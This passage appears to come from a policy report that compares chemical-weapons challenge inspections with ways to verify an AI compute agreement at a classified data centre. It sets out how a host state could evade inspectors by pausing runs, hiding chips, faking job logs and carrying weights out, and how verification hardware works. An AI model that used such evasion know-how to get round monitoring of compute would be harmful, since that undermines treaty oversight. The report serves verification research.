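The strategic situation may differ even more. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both ended with none of the banned types. Together they still had roughly 24,000 warheads on longer-range weapons, so a few hidden SS-20s would not have changed the balance of power. There may be no such balance in an AI race. If one undeclared training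 run could give a state a lasting lead, its rival would need much more certainty than Nitze asked for in 1987, and probably more access than either superpower was willing to grant.

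## How chemical weapons inspectors are admitted to secret sites

INF inspectors could visit only the sites on an agreed list. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, any member can ask for a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, including an undeclared secret military base. In return, the host gets detailed rights to protect other secrets the inspectors might come across.

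The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out both routine inspections of declared plants and challenge inspections. A Director-General runs its staff, and an Executive Council of 41 member states oversees the work. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), which records a workshop of 28 experts, describes challenge inspections as a "safety net" for sites that a state has left off its declaration.

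### From the request to the final report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives member states the right to request a challenge inspection. The requesting state writes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request names the host country, a point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule the requesting state thinks the host is breaking and the information behind its suspicion. Members should ask the host for an explanation first when they can, but they don't have to. A host that is asked has ten days to answer.

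The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Tucker calculates that 31 of the 41 members would have to vote against the inspection. If the Council fails to meet in time, the inspection goes ahead.

Most of the deadlines come from Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

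| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 12 hours after the request | The Council's power to stop the inspection ends |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive | The host receives the request and the location of the site |
| 12 hours after they arrive at the point of entry | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
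| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the inspectors to the perimeter, and they start watching the exits |
| 72 hours after they reach the perimeter | If the two sides still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes final |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives access inside the requested perimeter |
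| 84 hours after access | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| 24 hours after the end | The inspectors and the host finish reviewing the preliminary findings |
| 72 hours after the inspectors return to base | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the end | The host receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the end | The inspectors submit the final report |

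From arrival to the end of the inspection, the longest timetable is therefore

108 + 84 = 192 hours, or eight days.

Under the definitions in the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the 84 hours start when the host gives access and exclude briefings, which can add a few hours. Eight days is more than a quarter of the time a threshold training run would take at the reference site.

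A declared chemical plant has to open much sooner. The host must get the inspectors to its perimeter within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of at most three hours, for a total of 27 hours. At declared sites that once developed chemical weapons, the host has 12 hours instead of three. So a state that hid a site can keep inspectors out for over three days longer than a state that declared it. Presumably the negotiators accepted this because an undeclared site might hold any kind of secret, and the host would need time to conceal it.

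Inspectors have no fixed travel deadline, but they must arrive in "the minimum time possible". The OPCW has no aircraft, so in the workshop's hypothetical case, a team of 30 had to use commercial flights with room for ten passengers each.

### Five days' warning

Even with the minimum notice, a host may have five days (12 + 108 = 120 hours) before it must let anyone in. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves the site. For the next 24, the host can keep the record itself. According to Tucker, the OPCW considers this procedure "utterly lacking in credibility".

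Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can log, photograph and film the traffic coming out, and take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the outside. They can also inspect departing vehicles, though the host may limit what they see. They may not search people or private cars. During a trial at a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums. That makes sense when they are looking for a tank of nerve agent, but documents or a drive holding a model's weights could leave in a private car.

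The perimeter is also negotiable. The requesting state draws it at least ten metres outside any building, and the host may propose a larger one that contains all of the original. Tucker's experts thought a host might do this to keep inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait, and to have more places to put things it has moved out of the suspect building. The inspectors still keep their right of access to the area they first asked for.

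### What the host may hide, and what it then owes

At a declared site, the Chemical Weapons Convention ordinarily gives inspectors "unimpeded access", within the limits of any agreement about that site. In a challenge inspection, managed access applies instead, so the two sides negotiate access to each place. To protect information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, Part X lets the host:

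- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computers and switch off instruments that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the Convention's lists, or what those chemicals break down into;
- ask the inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings at random, or of rooms within a sensitive building;
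- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

The listed measures are examples, so a host can propose others. The host also has some control over what inspectors take away, even from the places it opens. Its staff normally take the photographs and samples, and its officials sit in on interviews.

Despite these rights, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches, and may not cite national security to conceal a violation. Whenever it gives less than full access, even to a single covered object or closed room, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. For example, if the host won't let inspectors examine a shrouded machine, it might lift part of the shroud or let one of them look into the room from the doorway.

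Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must admit the inspection team, and if it closes a room, it must still answer the inspectors' question about that room in some other way. A right of refusal would instead let the state turn the inspectors away and owe them nothing more.

The duty requires only reasonable effort from the host, which may not settle the question. No judge decides on the spot whether the host has done enough. The inspectors' report describes how much access they got and whether it allowed them to do their job. It goes to every member state, and the Executive Council then considers whether anyone broke the rules. It is also unclear who prevails in a dispute over covering a particular piece of equipment. Part X gives the host a right to protect sensitive equipment, but Tucker records the view that a host can use a managed-access technique only if the inspectors agree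 to it.

### Practice inspections at military sites

Governments tried these procedures on themselves before they signed the Convention. Archie Hamilton, a British defence minister, told Parliament that Britain had carried out six practice inspections at government sites in two years (Hansard, 1990). The inspections tested whether Britain could prove its compliance and still protect its secrets, "particularly at sensitive sites". Soldiers in the Soviet bloc were doing similar work, and the negotiators in Geneva received the Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility* (1990) about two weeks after Britain's analysis.

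John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summed up the British experience for the 2002 workshop: "No building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". He added that access should have limits and that hosts must prepare their sites carefully. Hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspicious, because the inspectors felt they were being led.

The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) gives the most detail about a single visit. In August 1989 five inspectors visited an air force ammunition depot that covered about 150 hectares and had some 35 ammunition stores and service buildings. They toured it by bus, then walked around the offices, workshops, medical station and scrapyard. They looked at what the staff wore, how the depot treated its liquid waste and whether plants were growing poorly. When they asked about guards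 and staff numbers, their escort refused to answer because the questions had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

The inspectors spent little of the visit on the ammunition, some of which was in containers they could not have examined without breaking the seals. The administrative area was unexpectedly informative, because people who work with nerve agents need protective clothing, decontamination equipment and a rescue service. The inspectors stopped after about six hours, when they no longer expected to learn anything important. The German government concluded that such a visit could dispel the suspicion "with sufficient certainty" without revealing sensitive information.

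This is good evidence that an honest host can clear itself quickly, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat. These inspectors were examining their own country's depot, the staff had a few days' warning, and the report doesn't mention any simulated weapons for the inspectors to find. The German government also set a condition that some hosts would dislike. If a reasonable suspicion remained, inspectors had to be able to enter even the sensitive areas, after the host had covered or removed what it needed to.

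American bases have mainly practised hosting inspections. Rau (2017) reported three days of training at Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado for teams that would help a base through an inspection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McConnell Serves as Pathfinder for Chemical Inspections* describes a similar week at a base in Kansas, involving about 100 airmen. These accounts show that the American armed forces take the possibility of an inspection seriously, but not how well an inspection would answer the question, and Tucker gives some reason for doubt. In exercises, the opening briefings at American military sites were among the worst anywhere, because the hosts tended to make them "as uninformative as possible". The Defense Department also regarded the full 108 hours as its absolute right.

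A British exercise showed why hosts worry about admitting an observer from the state that requested the inspection. The person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect, so the host shut him in a small room for the whole inspection. He called a press conference and accused the host of hiding essential information. A real host may refuse to admit an observer, but the final report must record the refusal.

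### When protection weakens the answer

Some of the host's protective measures make the inspectors' findings less reliable. In the workshop's imaginary case, the host let inspectors into five of the 15 rooms in a secret research laboratory, chosen at random. The inspectors had a one-in-three chance of entering the room with the forbidden work if there was only one, and a 57% chance of entering at least one such room if there were two. The experts thought this was probably the wrong place for random selection, which works best on buildings that look alike and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several suggested that the inspectors should first walk through the laboratory with every door open and then choose their five rooms.

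Analysis of samples can also reveal the host's other chemical secrets, so OPCW inspectors have to use "blinding" software, which withholds part of the result. At the strictest of its five levels, the machine reports only whether it has found one of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The chemist can't see which one, whether the match was exact or even whether the machine is working properly. Blinding also leaves out chemicals that are not on the Convention's lists, so it would miss a new nerve agent. The workshop preferred to let the host watch a full analysis. That would reassure a host worried about misconduct, but the inspectors would still see the chemical secrets.

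Britain and Norway have worked on the same problem for nuclear warheads, where foreign inspectors are not allowed to see the measurements. United Kingdom and Norway (2010) describe an "information barrier", a device that measures a radioactive source and displays only a pass or a fail. The two countries also developed managed access for people without security clearance. The UK-Norway Initiative (UKNI 2012) reports on an exercise in Norway in 2009 and a second one that examined how the host's security measures affect the inspection. A pass-or-fail device is close to the filter Daley wants for AI. The OPCW's experience suggests that inspectors will trust such a device only if they can test it themselves, for instance on a sample whose contents they know.

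### Why nobody has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection when the workshop met in 2002, five years after the Convention took effect. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) still treated such a request as unprecedented, and no request since then is publicly known. All the evidence on how well the procedure works therefore comes from exercises.

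The right to request a challenge inspection may have deterred some states from cheating, but deterrence can't fully explain why nobody has used it. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention but had not asked for an inspection, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. In April 2018, an American-led coalition launched airstrikes after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The 2019 article argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

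Accusers also want to protect their intelligence. Whatever they tell the Council is likely to leak, because its members report to their governments. But a request can be fairly vague, since the Convention sets no standard of proof, and the accuser can brief the inspectors in confidence. Accusers may also hold back for fear of a retaliatory inspection, especially if they have as many secret sites as the United States, although managed access should limit what such an inspection could reveal.

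The likely result may discourage accusers more. The workshop expected a guilty host to refuse entry to a building full of chemical weapons, whatever the law required, because being caught would cost it more than refusing. At best, inspectors might find what the experts called a "whiff of cordite". Suppose an accuser thinks there is a 64% chance of a violation, the figure in the earlier example of an alarm, and that an inspection would expose a real violation half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to

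(0.64 × 0.5) ÷ (0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36) = 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or about 47%.

The accuser is still very worried, while the host can tell the world that inspectors came and found nothing.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues noted a reluctance to accuse a powerful state's client, which could explain the Syrian case. But Russia, Syria's patron, would have needed 30 other votes on the Council to stop an inspection, though it could have helped Syria obstruct the inspectors or dismissed their findings afterwards. The coalition also needed a challenge inspection less because an OPCW fact-finding mission was already working in Syria with the government's consent and reached Douma two weeks after the attack.

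Challenge inspections also become harder to request when they go unused. The workshop's participants would have liked one or two a year, so that a request would seem less like an insult, but they expected many members to oppose making requests easier. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, which it could use without accusing the other.

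### Managed access under the Additional Protocol

The IAEA has a different version of managed access in its Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives its inspectors wider access in states that accept it. A host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, information useful for building nuclear weapons, or a site's safety and security. It cannot ask on grounds of general military secrecy, though the United States separately kept a right to exclude sites for national security reasons. Under managed access, the IAEA must still be able to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, a stricter test than reasonable effort. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting, so American locations must have a contact whom BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that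 handles these requests, can reach at any hour.

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA decides for itself when to ask for access, so no government has to make an accusation, and it asks routinely. But most of these visits are to places the state has declared. At other locations, inspectors may only take environmental samples, and a state that can't admit them only has to make a reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way. The IAEA also has an older power to demand special inspections of suspect sites. It used this power in 1993 to ask for access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

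## Inspecting a classified AI data centre

Suppose the host of the reference site admits inspectors on terms modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The site is on a military base and has ten halls, each with 10,000 chips in servers of eight. The host has declared one training run this year. The inspectors want to know whether this is an AI site, how many chips it holds, how the chips are connected, whether any have been removed, and whether an undeclared training run has taken place.

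No inspection of a classified AI data centre is publicly known, but most plans for AI agreements rely on such inspections. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not objections based on sovereignty, which would be strongest at a classified site.

### Whether it is an AI site

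The inspectors would first check that the host had taken them to the right place. The rules for chemical weapons inspections let inspectors use approved location-finding equipment and compare landmarks with a map, and both methods would work just as well for a data centre. The inspectors would need to come in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers video inspections as a cheaper way to check where chips are, but warns that a cheater could replace the live camera feed with an AI-generated one.

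Inspectors at the fence could tell from the substation and cooling equipment that the building holds a lot of computers. To learn what kind, they would need to look into a hall and have the host's staff open a server that the inspectors choose. They would then also see how densely the host packs its chips and how it cools them. The host could limit what they see by covering screens, labels and all but one row of racks. The inspectors still couldn't tell whether the site trains models or simulates weapons, but the reference agreement applies to certain types of chip regardless of their use.

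A visit could also quickly expose a false declaration, even without an exact chip count. If the building has too little space or cooling for 100,000 chips, some of the declared chips must be somewhere else.

### How many chips it holds

The host might have moved some of its declared chips to a secret site, or it might be hiding undeclared chips at this one.

To look for missing chips, inspectors can pick serial numbers at random from the host's list and ask to see those chips. In slightly simplified form, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives the number they need to examine as

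n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N),

where p is the desired chance of finding a violation, M is the number of missing chips and N is the number declared. For a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 of the 100,000 chips have gone, the inspectors need to examine only 22. To notice 1,000 missing chips, they need to examine 230. The smaller loss matters less, because 1,000 chips would take about eight years to complete a threshold run.

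The chemical rules let a host offer inspectors a random choice of buildings or rooms, but in a data centre inspectors should choose chips at random instead. If the host had emptied one of ten halls, inspectors who chose three halls would have a 30% chance of finding the empty one. Checking 22 chips chosen from all ten halls would give them a 90% chance. They might not need to enter the halls. The host's staff could bring each chosen server to a separate room within a few minutes, while inspectors watched the doors to make sure nobody brought it in from outside.

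The full list of serial numbers could reveal who supplied the chips, which would be a problem for a Chinese site that used smuggled ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the host hand over an encrypted list at the start and later decrypt only the entries that the inspectors pick. The host then can't change the list and reveals very little of it. Someone could still forge serial numbers, so the inspectors would also want to test a few of the chips.

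The check would interrupt some of the host's computing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, 22 checks would idle about 2% of the site's chips for a day. By comparison, a full inventory at a large nuclear plant can take ten inspectors one to two weeks.

Extra chips are harder to find because they aren't on any list. The host could put them among the declared servers, in rooms that supposedly hold none or in secret rooms, or move them from room to room ahead of the inspectors. The inspectors would have to count the racks in every hall, compare the building with its plans and watch the doors as they went. The host could cover the racks as long as the inspectors could still count them, just as START I allowed warheads to be covered during inspections.

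Inspectors could also check the electricity meter, since 10,000 extra chips would add about 13 megawatts to the site's 130. Scher and Thiergart warn that this check is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

### How the chips are connected

A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions by itself. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent large training runs. The host would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. Their example speeds are 400 gigabits a second inside a pod and one megabit a second outside it. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without looking at any code.

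One pod would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. To share the work, pods would have to send each other their adjustments to the model. For a model with 405 billion weights, the size Scher and Thiergart use as an example, one full set of adjustments at 16 bits per weight is about 6.5 trillion bits, which would take 16 seconds to send over the fast link and 75 days over the slow one. Even compressed to one bit per weight, it would take nearly five days over the slow link, and training normally needs many thousands of these exchanges. New training methods might need far fewer, so the parties would have to review the limits regularly.

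The inspectors might learn the host's network design, which developers try to keep secret. The host could cover the inside of each pod and show only the cables leaving it. To stop pods from communicating by hidden radio, Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each one in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A classified site may already have shielded rooms to keep signals from escaping.

The host would give up a lot by accepting these limits. It would need the fast links for its declared run, so somebody would have to switch them on for that month and then off. The host would also have to run weapons simulations elsewhere, because they tend to need fast links between many chips. If it refused the limits, the inspectors would find a site wired for a large training run, as they should expect at a site that has declared one.

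### Whether chips have left

Chemical inspectors watch the exits for tankers and drums, and inspectors at a data centre could watch for large shipments of chips in the same way. If a server holding eight chips weighs 130 kilograms, moving 10,000 chips means moving more than 160 tonnes. But the host could have moved the chips months before the visit, so the inspectors would have to rely mostly on serial numbers. If they asked to see particular chips, the host might claim that it had just shipped them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes preventing this excuse by requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period.

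Between visits, seals and cameras could do some of the monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to the seals that the IAEA puts on containers of nuclear material and checks for tampering. Similar seals could go on server cabinets, although staff would have to break them for every repair. Cameras would reveal how often parts fail and who enters the halls. To limit this, the host could point them only at the cabinet doors and let inspectors watch the recordings on site.

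Seals and cameras can't keep a model's weights inside the building. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. During a training run, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model they can resume from after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that this copy is also portable. Under the chemical rules, the host would have five days to take a copy out, and the inspectors could not search staff as they left.

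Scher and Thiergart discuss keeping weights in the data centre where they were trained. That would take security strong enough to stop the host's own employees from removing them, possibly on the host's orders. Inspectors should therefore not expect a secretly trained model to still be there when they arrive.

### Whether an undeclared run took place

A plant that has made nerve agent may still hold traces of it or its breakdown products, and the owner can't be sure of removing them all. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Chips keep no useful trace of a finished run once they have been used for other work. The remaining evidence is workload records, checkpoints, electricity readings and staff memories, and the host controls almost all of it.

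Letting the host cover equipment causes more trouble at a data centre than at a chemical site, because a data centre's computers hold the evidence. The rules for chemical inspections let the host shroud its computers and log them off, since those inspectors are interested in chemicals.

The host could offer a simple log of the type and size of each job. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably fake one, for instance by recording a large run as several small ones. They also consider letting inspectors read the project's code. They think this method could be ready in one to two years and would not be especially hard technically. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar review of training code, but notes that it only works for chips already under monitoring. Either review would expose the host's training methods. If the site also analysed intercepted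 messages, the code might reveal what the host can intercept.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a compromise in which an inspector reads the code for one permitted job while measuring how much power the chips use. Afterwards, monitors check only that the power use still matches that measurement. This would suit a site that did the same work for months, but an inspector would have to read the code for every new job.

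Interviews with staff could produce evidence that isn't in the host's records. Scher and Thiergart propose holding them in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety, whereas the rules for chemical weapons inspections let the host's officials listen. Staff at a classified site would also need legal permission to answer. The host could limit that permission to a few agreed questions, such as whether staff knew of a large run that the host had not declared.

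Baker and colleagues consider the value of interviews uncertain because it depends on how well people lie. If ten employees knew about a run and each had an independent 10% chance of revealing it, inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding out. A careful host would lower that chance by telling fewer people and rehearsing their answers with them.

### An eight-day inspection and a 29-day run

If the host used all the time the chemical rules allow, the inspectors would have to request their visit by the 24th day of a 29-day run to get inside before it finished. They would also need a reason to suspect a run by then, but the start of a run changes little outside the building.

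An earlier request might not help, because the host could save a checkpoint, give the chips ordinary work while the inspectors were there, and resume the run when they left. Pausing only for the 84 hours of access would lengthen the run from 29 days to about 33. Even if inspectors reached the site within nine hours, as the INF Treaty required, the host would still have time to pause the run, because saving a checkpoint usually takes minutes.

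To rule out a threshold run, monitors would need evidence from the whole year. The reference site has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a threshold run uses about 69 million, or 8%. The monitors would therefore have to account for more than 92% of the site's chip-hours.

Power readings alone fall well short of that. Kimpson and colleagues found that a cheat could hide 41% of capacity from them, which would let the reference site complete a threshold run in about 71 days. Re-running the declared work under ideal conditions would lengthen that time to about 16 months.

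*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level, which the scale's designers call "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring.

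Inspectors could live at the site, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, but they could not tell what a rack is computing by looking at it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. Inspectors would then visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with it. The agreement would also have to limit the hardware's total downtime, because a host could spread a whole training run across outages that added up to 29 days.

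If the host rejects continuous monitoring, it could switch the chips off outside the declared run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires this wherever other checks can't give enough assurance. Inspectors can easily confirm that the chips are off, but the host would lose use of the site for eleven months of the year.

### Foreign inspectors in a classified building

Foreign inspectors would not have the host's security clearance, so the host would have to escort them throughout and remove or cover every secret in the rooms they visited and on the route to them. Armed forces have experience with this. In the US, for example, trained staff from the Department of Defense's Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program advise sites that face inspections or overflights.

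The inspectors' nationality would be a bigger problem than it is for chemical sites. A challenge inspection team under the Chemical Weapons Convention can't include anyone from the accusing or accused state. The reference agreement has only two parties, so unless they recruited inspectors from other countries, each would have to let its main rival's inspectors into a secret site.

Classified buildings usually ban phones, cameras and other devices that can record or transmit, but inspectors would need at least a way to read serial numbers and measure power. They could bring two identical sets of equipment and let the host choose one to take apart. They would use the other set and leave it behind, so that any hidden recording stayed in the building.

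Electronic equipment also gives off faint stray signals, from which a nearby receiver can sometimes recover data. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, security standards for data centres rarely require enough protection against this except in classified settings. A purpose-built classified site would probably have shielding, but an inspector's device would be inside the shielding. A commercial data centre taken over by a government might have none, so even instruments in the strip outside the perimeter could be close enough to recover data.

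An inspector who can recognise a disguised training run can also learn a lot from cable layouts, cooling pipes and a bin of failed parts, and might later take that knowledge to a company in their own country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years.

The inspectorate could divide the work between technicians, who would count racks and check serial numbers, and one or two specialists, who would examine code on the host's computers without entering the halls. The chemical weapons rules set a precedent by letting a host, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Scher and colleagues also suggest using more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities. That would reduce what inspectors could learn by looking, but the other side would have to trust the devices more.

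### Keeping AI sites away from military ones

Scher and Thiergart advise states not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because inspectors might learn other secrets there. They also advise against mixing AI chips with other computing. They rate both measures as highly feasible within one to two years.

At the reference site, inspectors would have to cross the base to reach the data centre, passing whatever else the armed forces keep there. A separate site would have its own road, gate and substation. The substation's meter would measure only the AI site, so an unexplained 13 megawatts would be much easier to notice. The data centre's staff would also know fewer unrelated secrets, so the host could more safely let them talk to inspectors.

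The host would have reasons to object. A base already has guards and restricted airspace, and moving 100,000 chips would be slow and expensive. Separation also does nothing to protect the AI project's own secrets. Giving the existing data centre its own fence, entrance and meter would be cheaper. The host could also train large models at a separate site and accept slow links between the chips that stayed on the base. Inspectors would still have to visit the base to check those links, but would not need to read any code there.

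### What a visit could establish

The table assumes one visit, with no monitoring devices already in place.

| Question | What inspectors could establish | What they could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an AI site? | That it holds chips the agreement covers, or could not hold the declared number | That the host uses the chips for something other than what it says |
| How many chips does it hold? | With 90% confidence, that fewer than 10,000 are missing | Forged serial numbers, or extra chips in places they could not enter |
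| How are they connected? | Whether the chips could work together on a large run that day | Different cabling the week before |
| Have chips left? | That the chips they sampled are still there | That someone has taken out chips the host never declared, or a copy of the weights |
| Was there an undeclared run? | That records or staff accounts contradict the declaration, if they do | A run that the host had finished or paused |

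Suppose analysts thought there was a 10% chance that the host had diverted 10,000 chips and a 10% chance that it had carried out an undeclared run. If inspectors found all 22 sampled chips, the chance of a diversion would fall to about 1%. If inspectors would notice evidence of an undeclared run only one time in five, finding none would lower the chance of a run only to about 8%.

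## Whether armed forces would accept verification devices on their AI chips

Visiting inspectors could count most of the chips at the reference site but would learn little about what those chips had computed. Devices kept there all year could provide that information. But the host would have to install equipment its main rival helped design next to computers it might depend on in a war.

### What the devices would prove

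Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence), and three are the hardware methods introduced earlier (chip security features, network taps and sensors). Each layer is meant to expose a violation on its own. The layers also protect one another, because a state would need engineers to tamper with its chips, and one of them might report it.

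A location check is simpler than any of the hardware layers. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has extracted the key and is answering from closer to the server. An inspector could use this check to detect that a chip had gone abroad, but not to distinguish the reference site from a bunker 50 kilometres away.

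Signed reports from the chip would give inspectors much more information. They rely on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record every job and sign a certificate stating which code and data produced which result. The chip would also keep a count of the certificates, which nobody could turn back, so a host that deleted the certificate for a forbidden run would leave a gap. A related feature, confidential computing, would let an inspector run an agreed program on the records without seeing them. Together these features could show how many operations each job used and whether one run had started from the weights of another.

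Network taps copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing all the data from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps have to sample. A tap on the links between individual chips would capture the most data, but those links use proprietary technology that manufacturers would have to redesign. Taps between servers are easier to build but miss the traffic among the eight chips inside each server.

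Inspectors could also re-run samples of the work on chips they trust and see whether the results match. Suppose the host keeps a record of the reference site's computing for a whole year, but disguises an undeclared threshold run, about 8% of the total, as permitted work. If re-running a false segment always exposes it, inspectors who pick 28 segments at random have a 90% chance of catching the run:

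1 − 0.92²⁸ = 0.90.

If each segment is 1,000 chip-hours, or 36 seconds of work for the whole site, 100 trusted chips could re-run all 28 segments in about 12 days. This gives inspectors a far better chance than the 25% they would get from examining three random months of records. But Baker and colleagues warn that a host might be able to forge results for work it never did, and inspectors would need further tests to catch this. They would also need sensors to confirm that the record covered all the chips' time.

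### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues combine several of these ideas. Their scheme needs narrow-purpose devices in each state's data centres and one neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together. It would work roughly like this:

1. While the host's chips work, a device on the network computes a short string from the data, called a cryptographic commitment. The string doesn't reveal the data, but the host can't later produce different data that match it.
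2. When inspectors want to check a piece of work, the host sends the real code and data to the neutral centre.
3. The centre confirms that they match the commitment and runs the agreed tests on them.
4. Only the test results leave the centre.

In a second version of the scheme, the confidential computing features of existing chips produce the commitments. States could use both versions at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

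A military host would probably dislike step 2 most, because classified code would leave its base for a building that its rival helps run. Baker and colleagues offer a variation that could suit the host better. The inspecting side supplies a small trusted cluster and secures the chips, while people the host trusts control the room, block radio signals and check that nobody walks out with a storage device. If the room were on the host's base, the secrets would stay there. The inspecting side would then have to leave its trusted chips on a rival's military base and rely on seals, cameras and its own staff to protect them.

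### How far the technology has got

Location checks are the closest to being used. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how he and his colleagues compared ways of catching chip smugglers. They judged only physical inspections and timed replies from chips to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, timed replies always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed replies. A government could also spend far more than a smuggler on extracting a chip's key.

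The features used to produce signed reports are already on sale. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced forms of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a trial of private safety tests with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected servers. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the host of a data centre always has. If such a flaw could be fixed only by replacing the chips, doing so at the reference site would cost about $3 billion, at $30,000 per chip.

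Devices outside the chip are at the pilot stage. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a system that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring devices to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks them and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has a reason to sound optimistic, and a rack usually holds a few dozen chips, not 100,000. Still, in early 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems they listed were getting little or no work.

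Harack and colleagues think narrow-purpose devices might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and install. New functions inside leading chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. The estimate of several months probably leaves out much of the time a security agency would want to spend trying to break the devices.

| Method | What it would prove at the reference site | Readiness in late 2026 |
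|---|---|---|
| Location check | That a chip is within some hundreds of kilometres of a known point | Probably feasible on current chips |
| Signed reports | What each job was and how many operations it used | On sale, but too weak against a hostile state |
| Network taps | That the traffic fits the declared work | Pilot on a single rack |
| Sensors and re-running | That the recorded work is real and fills nearly all the chips' time | Experiments and small pilots |

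AI developers have begun to ask for government help with this kind of work. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the statement, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but do not call for a slowdown now.

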